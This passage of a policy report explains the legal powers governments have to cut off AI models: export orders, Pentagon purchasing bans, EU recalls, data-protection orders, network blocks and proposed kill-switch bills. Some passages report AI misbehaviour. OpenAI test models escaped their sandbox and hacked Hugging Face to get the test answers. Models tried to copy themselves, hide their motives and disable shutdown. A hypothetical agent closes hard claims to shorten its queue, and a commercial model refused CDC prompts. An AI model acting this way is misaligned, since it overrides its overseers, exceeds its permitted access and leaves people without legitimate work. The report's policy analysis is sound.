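An organisation may not be able to get the model it wants under local control. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that when Claude became generally available in Foundry, customers could choose worldwide processing or a US data zone, but not a European one. Safeguards could also send flagged material to Anthropic for review, even from the version on Azure. A consultant quoted by InfoQ said that a big Dutch bank had banned the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason.

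An insurer that worries mainly about American orders would get more protection from a European-owned provider running an open-weight model. That provider would still need American chips to expand, and it would have to follow European sanctions, like those imposed on Nayara.

### Telling a cut-off from an outage

When the claims tool stops, the person on duty may not know whether the provider has a fault or has deliberately cut off service. On 20 October 2025, a software fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for most of a day. The outage was unintentional, and AWS's engineers were working to restore service. If a provider has suspended a customer, its engineers may have no fault to fix.

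The operator can start with the error message. A server fault usually produces a code beginning with 5, whereas code 403 means that the server refused the request. A mistake in the insurer's own access rules can also produce a 403, so the operator should check those rules for recent changes. If other customers report the same trouble, the insurer's account probably hasn't been suspended, but the vendor may have withdrawn the model from everyone. Status pages are of limited help, because providers posted the June withdrawal of Fable 5 there as an incident, much like a fault.

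Outages and suspensions need different fallbacks. A copy of the claims tool in another AWS region may survive a fault in Virginia, but a suspension will stop it too if it belongs to the same account. Cloud contracts also commonly credit customers for hours lost to an outage but exclude hours lost to a suspension.

If the provider suspends its account, the operator needs a lawyer, the contract and the provider's contact details for appeals, and must be able to reach them without that account. The insurer should use paper or a different company to store those details, a recent copy of its claims records and the instructions for working by hand.

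## What governments can already order

When governments have cut off AI models, they have mostly used laws written for other purposes, such as controlling exports, government purchasing, personal data or the internet. The EU AI Act is the main exception. Who is affected depends on the power used. An export order can stop the vendor everywhere, a purchasing ban stops only some of its customers, and a network block stops only people in one country.

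### Export control: the legal basis of the June order

The June 2026 letter that cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad and to whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the regulations, can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. BIS does not have to consult anyone or publish anything first, and the requirement can take effect at once.

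Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The June letter covered every foreign national, wherever they were. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations' definition of "foreign national" includes companies incorporated outside the US, so a German insurer would have counted as foreign even if all its claims handlers were American.

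The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two legal provisions. Under the first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, BIS may require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines such a use narrowly, as developing, making, operating or repairing weapons and certain other military items to support the intelligence or reconnaissance arm of a country's armed forces.

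In his letter, Lutnick applied this rule to a nurse in Denmark as well as a Russian intelligence officer, without explaining which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government's best defence is probably that Anthropic could not check nationality, so any account might have belonged to a Russian officer, but the same argument would justify closing almost any online service to the whole world.

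Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, which helps explain why the company negotiated instead.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A new AI model fits that description more easily than a rule about military intelligence, but the government still has to show that using the model involves an export.

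### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Suppose a claims handler in Lyon sends a question to Fable 5, which is running in a data centre in Virginia. The reply goes to France, but the weights stay in the data centre. If the handler were a French citizen working in Chicago on a temporary visa, the reply would stay in the US too.

Under the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. An engineer who shows a foreign colleague the design of a controlled chip has therefore made an export without sending anything abroad.

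The case in Chicago depends on whether Anthropic "releases" its technology when it answers a prompt. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard essay applies this to Fable 5, arguing that it is "a considerable stretch" to call an answer a release when the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

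Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because a laboratory that distils a model may get much of its ability without ever seeing the code, and gaining that ability is arguably closer to what export controls are meant to prevent.

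Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government. Writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, he thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for the order. He considered three things that it might control:

| What the order might control | Whom it would reach | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign staff | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
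| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who get such answers past the filters | Arguably, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtfully, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software |

The published letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The government had therefore chosen the broadest option, which Rozenshtein had also found doubtful. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay's author reach different conclusions, but both accept that the weights are technology and doubt that ordinary use of a model is an export. The House of Representatives apparently had a similar doubt in January, when it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

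Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that a company has widely disseminated. The Harvard essay calls this option plausible, but it fits poorly with the argument about release, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has disseminated technology to users who never receive it.

Other laws might not have served the government better. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the export-control list, giving the Commerce Department firmer authority at least over the weights, but the department rescinded it under President Trump in May 2025.

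Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes using export law to restrict mere use of a model as unprecedented. Doing so often may also harm a country's trade. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers and other countries to develop such suppliers. He cites encryption, communications satellites and night-vision equipment as earlier examples. This risk is a reason for governments to show restraint, but it does not give customers grounds to sue.

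### Legion's lawsuit

One customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech that builds legal software with AI, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it calls integral to its platform, and argues that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion also argues that the models and their answers are informational materials.

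Legion had to frame its case this way partly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

The government could also argue that Legion's complaint was really with Anthropic, because the order formally left American companies free to use Fable 5. Legion could answer that Anthropic had no other way to comply.

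Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the order Legion wanted the judge to vacate was no longer in effect. Federal courts normally dismiss a case once nothing remains to decide. They can make an exception if the government might do the same thing again, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. There appears to be no reported ruling on the merits, so whether a prompt and a reply amount to an export remains unsettled.

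### The Pentagon's purchasing ban

A government can also stop buying a model without having to argue that export controls apply. One government's dispute with Anthropic was about how many other customers it could order to stop buying too.

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Act is a rare example of a government power to keep a model available, but Hegseth did not invoke it.

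Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Some agencies acted within hours, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude that day. The Pentagon, which used Claude in its national security work, gave itself 180 days to remove it.

Hegseth went further and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. An insurer with one contract to cover army vehicles would have had to stop using Claude for its household claims too.

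He then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged them in different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What kind of conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also manipulation that stops a product from working |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
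| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Present effect | None; the court set the designation aside | In force, though Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had acted without first giving the company a hearing. She also found that section 3252 did not let Hegseth order contractors to boycott Anthropic. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. The day after the formal designation, the memorandum's writer, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract, which is strong evidence that the government did not genuinely fear sabotage. Lin's injunction still allows the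 Pentagon to end its own contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition. According to quotations from the ruling in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but disagreed with her about the cause of the ban. It attributed the ban to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to the company's views on AI regulation.

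The two courts also examined whether a vendor can switch off a model that a customer already holds. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in training, and that the Pentagon would need new versions. Anthropic's evidence and the majority's answer both seem right, and only Anthropic could supply those new versions.

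Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A milder problem of this kind had occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve it. The incident shows that a model's training can interfere with a customer's work, but it is weak evidence that the vendor is a national security risk.

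Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and subversion, and warned that the next vendor would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, warns of uncertainty for contractors. The warning is unsurprising because CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, but contractors do now have to guess which contract terms might count as manipulation.

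A vendor can challenge such a designation in court, but the ruling may come late. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the 2018 law a company has 60 days from notice of its exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic petitioned within days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused in April to suspend the designation and ruled in late September. The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude had nominally ended about three weeks earlier.

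Anthropic petitioned for the rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

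### California's own review

A purchasing ban binds only the government that imposes it and the contractors it can reach. Other governments may still buy from the banned company, and California has set up a procedure for doing so. *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 March 2026, requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, two state departments must issue guidance so that Californian agencies can easily keep buying from that company.

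The order may not cover Anthropic's case, because it refers to "new" designations and Newsom signed it almost four weeks after Hegseth designated the company. The officer may also review other federal purchasing changes, which could bring the case within the order. But the order gives vendors no rights enforceable in court, and it protects only the state's purchases. California could not have kept Fable 5 running for its agencies in June, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model from everyone.

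### Product rules in the EU

Constantin (2026) remarks in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe. The EU AI Act works mainly as product regulation and lets authorities restrict, withdraw or recall an AI system. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall also affects existing customers and can include disabling the system's use.

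National authorities have had these powers under the Act since 2 August 2026. An authority can evaluate a system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues such an order, except in an emergency.

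If the company does not comply, the authority can provisionally ban the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited use of AI. If nobody objects, the other member states must restrict the system too.

Until the postponed high-risk requirements take effect, authorities can mainly enforce the prohibitions and disclosure duties. They are unlikely to soon order the recall of a tool that drafts claims letters.

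Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had a separate power to request that vendors restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A vendor that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may discuss the problem with the vendor first and accept binding commitments instead. The power is four months old, so it is hard to tell how readily the Commission would use it.

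A withdrawal under the Act would stop the vendor from supplying the model in the EU but not elsewhere. Vendors already restrict their services by country, which is much easier than checking each user's nationality. The insurer's Paris office could lose a model that its London office kept.

### Personal data: Italy and DeepSeek

Data protection authorities can act faster because European law already lets them limit or ban the processing of personal data. They may be able to act simply because a company cannot account for what it does with people's information, and they don't need to show that its model is dangerous.

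On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what data they collected, where they stored it and what they used to train their models, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this wholly inadequate, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

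DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. People who had already installed it could reportedly keep using it, and the website still worked for some time. An order to a company with no office or staff in the country depends heavily on whether that company is willing to obey.

The Garante had more success with OpenAI in 2023. After a similar order at the end of March, OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored the service about four weeks later with changes to its privacy notices and age checks. OpenAI wanted to continue doing business in Europe, whereas DeepSeek had denied doing business in Italy.

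DeepSeek had also published the weights of its best-known model ten days before the Garante's order. An Italian insurer running that model on its own machines would have sent no data to DeepSeek, so the order would not have affected it, though the insurer would still have been responsible for its customers' data. A data protection authority can order a deployer to stop sending customers' letters to a vendor. The deployer then receives the order and can appeal against it in its own name.

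### Network blocks: Grok in January 2026

When a company abroad does not cooperate, a government can order its own internet providers to block the service. In January 2026 three countries did this to Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week.

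Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to xAI and to X, the social network where many people used Grok. It concluded that the companies relied too much on users to report harmful images. X then restricted the editing of pictures of real people. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok later in January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

Such blocks commonly work by preventing an internet provider's customers from looking up the service's address. People in Malaysia could reportedly get around the block by changing a setting or using a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. Grok also remained available inside X. The blocks were therefore a weak way to stop determined users, though they may have helped persuade X to change the product.

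Under such a block, the insurer's Malaysian staff would lose access to Grok through its website. A claims tool that called the same model from a server in Singapore might still work for them, because its requests to the model would not pass through a Malaysian internet provider. The insurer would then need legal advice on whether it could keep using the tool, since doing so could be unlawful even if the tool still worked.

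### Who has to stop, and who may object

The party that receives and obeys an order often needs the model less than someone else does, but usually only that party has a clear right to challenge the order.

| Power | Who has to act | Who loses the model | Who can challenge the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order | Vendor | Foreign users, or everyone if the vendor cannot separate them | Vendor; customers have a harder case |
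| Supply-chain designation | The agency and its contractors | The same agency and contractors, for the work it covers | Vendor |
| EU withdrawal or recall | Usually the vendor | Customers in the EU | Vendor; a customer only in unusual cases |
| Data protection order | Vendor or deployer, whichever receives it | Users in that country | The company that receives it |
| Network block | Internet providers | People connecting from that country | Depends on local law |

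A European insurer that lost access to a model because of an American export order would be in the worst position. As in June, only the vendor could apply for a licence. The insurer could hardly rely on the US Constitution either, since foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Judge Lin noted in passing that foreign adversaries lack due process rights. The insurer might still argue, as Legion did, that Commerce exceeded its powers, but it would have to persuade an American court to hear a case from a customer the order was meant to exclude.

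An insurer would be in a slightly better position under EU law. A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision concerns it directly and, in most cases, individually. An insurer that uses the same model as thousands of other businesses would struggle to show that a withdrawal concerned it individually. It could more easily complain to a regulator that a vendor was breaking the AI Act, but a successful complaint might lead the regulator to take the model away.

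## Laws proposed to let governments order a shutdown

The US government used export law to stop Fable 5 in June because it had no law written for switching off an AI model. Members of Congress, Anthropic and the state of California have since proposed such laws, and the British government has refused to propose one. None had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ mainly on who should decide, and on whether a judge should examine the evidence before or after the shutdown.

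### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to switch their systems off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers a company that runs a large AI system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through an API or a hosted service. The computing used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The department would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

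The definition doesn't require a company to have developed the model, so a cloud provider that earns enough from reselling Claude might also come under the bill. The insurer would not, because only its own staff use the claims tool. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* quotes a lawyer, Bhargava, who says the high threshold should ease worries that the bill will reach "the everyday deployer". Bhargava is right about the bill's duties, but an order to the vendor would still stop the insurer's tool.

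A covered company would have to remain able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After an incident, the secretary could order the vendor to suspend the insurer's account without suspending anyone else's. The insurer could not appeal under the bill, because only the company that receives the order may challenge it.

When the department writes the detailed rules, it must consider requiring milder measures where there is evidence of a credible risk. These include throttling the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving a service that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It doesn't have to adopt any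 of these measures, so customers can't count on being moved to a backup.

The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident is covered if a system's unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage, if a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, or if it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The term also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

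Loss of control is by far the broadest of these, because it requires no damage. Suppose the insurer used a covered model as an agent, and the agent began closing difficult claims to shorten its queue. The insurer did not intend that goal, so on a literal reading the secretary could issue an order to the vendor. The order would have to be "proportionate", and a department is unlikely to shut down a leading model over a few mishandled claims, but the bill lets the secretary judge what is proportionate.

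After an order, the company would face these deadlines:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company saves the weights and usage records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | The secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal |
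| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the D.C. Circuit to review it |

If the order came on a Monday morning and the company used its full 48 hours, the secretary would have until the following Monday to respond. The insurer could spend that week drafting letters by hand. Court review might take months, as it did when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order.

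A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day, and up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other requirements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, calls the larger fine highly affordable for a company that would otherwise have to stop serving its model. That is true of the biggest vendors, since one that earned $20 billion a year from its models would take in about $55 million a day. But a company just above the $500 million threshold takes in only about $1.4 million a day, so either fine would be ruinous. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce an order, which Mowshowitz thinks matters more than the fines.

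### Two incidents the sponsors cite

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Fable 5 shutdown in June and an incident at OpenAI in July, but the bill's text doesn't fit either event well.

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have counted as a covered incident. It caused no deaths and no known damage, and it was Amazon's researchers, not the model, who got around the safeguards. The government could argue that Anthropic never intended its model to write exploit code, but that reading would turn almost every successful jailbreak into a loss of control. The researchers were also testing the model, and the bill excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

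Mowshowitz also noticed that the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a new model may not be covered at first. Fable 5 was three days old when the government acted. Anthropic would be exempt for this reason only if the test applies to each model separately, which the bill leaves unclear. The secretary would therefore have had weak grounds for an order on 12 June. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, since the bill does not affect export controls.

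In July, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The government could respond that the test covered only the isolated environment and that nobody had arranged for Hugging Face to take part.

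The government's reading seems better, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would have good reason to dispute that reading. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, six days before OpenAI's security tool raised its alert, so the drafters cannot have had this case in mind. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would fix the problem.

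Even if the incident qualified, an order probably would not have helped. OpenAI could already stop its test runs, and a legal duty to have a working switch would not have helped its staff work out sooner what the alert meant. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. The incident gives her some support on this point.

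### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

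Independent evaluators would assess the models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend it.

These thresholds are far higher than those in H.R. 9917, but Anthropic's draft would let the government act before anyone had been hurt. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary could act only after an incident, though the incident need not have caused any damage.

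Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make a dangerous model very hard to block. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits.

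Hashim thinks a company wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. Hashim is probably right about the motive, but a rule can serve Anthropic's interests and still be sound. A judge who had seen Amazon's report in June would have wanted to know how a few minor, known vulnerabilities could lead to a billion dollars of damage. At least as Hashim and Bot Mutiny describe it, the draft doesn't provide for a quick temporary order when the evidence is alarming but incomplete.

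There is no known plan to introduce the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Congress has several other proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let the government stop the deployment of risky models and would require evaluators to be licensed. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) also links to a Senate bill and to a second House bill, by Representative Kean.

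### California recommends a switch, and Britain declines one

California has gone further than Congress towards creating such a power, but has not yet created one. In September, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to report on whether a "kill switch" for the most advanced models was feasible, with independent organisations regularly checking that it worked.

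Recommendations described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. This would give the state a narrower role than the secretary would have under H.R. 9917. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days now.

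These are still recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". A federal law might cancel that authority. Hashim reports that both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on advanced AI, and that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

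In September the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026) reports the refusal in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline's argument is that a country with a kill switch would still face superintelligent systems built in the US. This is a fair point about models that run in American data centres, which a British minister could not switch off. It is less persuasive about access from Britain, because the government could order vendors to stop serving British customers, much as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT.

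### Whether the government should have a switch

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter of H.R. 9917 quoted by Lieu's office, says that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes their control. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring this ability. Asking voters about a guaranteed off switch invites agreement, so the result is weak evidence of whether they want the homeland security secretary to operate it.

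Critics can answer that the government stopped two models in June without any new law. But it did so with export controls, which concern foreign access. They would do little to stop a malfunctioning model that only Americans were using, if its vendor could tell Americans from foreigners. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view of the June order, which is that the government has enormous power over these models and no coherent legal framework for using it.

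Abuse is a more serious worry. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes the power to switch off a widely used model "at once and unilaterally" as a new instrument of state power. A government could use it to punish a company that had criticised it. It could also overlook an incident at a company it liked, because H.R. 9917 permits but does not require the secretary to act. Such abuse is plausible, given that Judge Lin found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

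The bill has more safeguards than the June letter did. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress, and a court could review the order. But a government could avoid these safeguards by using export controls again. Anthropic's draft deals with this problem better by barring other agencies from suspending a model, though it is less clear whether the Commerce Department itself could still use an export order.

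Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who would use one but is much vaguer about when, because its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" could describe a catastrophe or an ordinary bug.

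A shutdown can also do harm. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader stop may cause more disruption, and advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further in their Washington Examiner article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). A mechanism that can halt a model everywhere would be a valuable target for attackers, which is at least one good reason to worry.

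Supporters can reply that H.R. 9917 provides for throttling and backups, so an order need not shut a system down completely. Those provisions would help most if the department made them compulsory. An insurer that uses a covered model to release emergency payments would want the vendor to slow the service down or move it to an earlier version, which the bill allows but does not guarantee.

A shutdown order might not work. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly cut the electricity, the last resort, within the law. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data centres going when they lost their connection to the grid. A large vendor also runs the same model in several data centres, so if one lost power, the others might take over its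 work.

An order to the vendor avoids most of these difficulties. Anthropic withdrew its models everywhere in an evening without cutting any power. The hard case is a vendor that refuses to comply or has lost control of its system. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. H.R. 9917 would let the department inspect a company to check that it had obeyed, but officials could not shut the system down themselves. They would have to go to court, which Colgan and colleagues also consider the realistic route when a company will not cooperate.

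No such order can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Mowshowitz complains that open models in effect get special treatment because they are unsafe in this way. In the week of the June order, two Chinese laboratories released capable models that anyone could download, according to Transformer. Lieu answered in an August interview (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced closed models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies. A law that covers only those models could still prevent some harm, but it would also give customers worried about government orders a reason to choose an open model.

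### What each proposal would give a deployer

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What a deployer would get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of homeland security | Notice after the order, where practicable; a backup only if the department's rules require one | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A judge who must consider harm to users; no notice or backup in the reported terms | Circulated privately, then leaked |
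| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company refuses to act | No notice or backup in the published summary | Awaiting a bill |
| UK position | Nobody | Nothing | Government refused in September |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) was introduced on 23 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it that year. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

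H.R. 9917 would give customers slightly better notice than they got in June. The vendor would have to tell each operator and user about the order and how far it might affect them, so a notice labelled "minor" would not be enough. But this duty would begin only when the vendor received the order, and the vendor could switch the model off before sending the notice. If the model were built into another company's software, the insurer might learn of the shutdown from that company, or from a claims handler who had stopped receiving drafts.

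## Contracts, second suppliers and self-hosted models

None of the proposed shutdown laws would keep the insurer's claims tool running, so the insurer has to arrange that itself. It can negotiate a better contract, sign up a second supplier, run a model whose weights it holds, or prepare staff to write letters without the tool. A better contract is the cheapest option but protects the insurer least, because the insurer still has nothing to run if the vendor stops the service.

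### Clauses worth asking for

Standard vendor terms offer little notice and small remedies, and most customers lack the bargaining power to change them. European insurers, however, can tell a vendor that they may not lawfully sign without certain clauses. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires those clauses in their contracts with technology suppliers.

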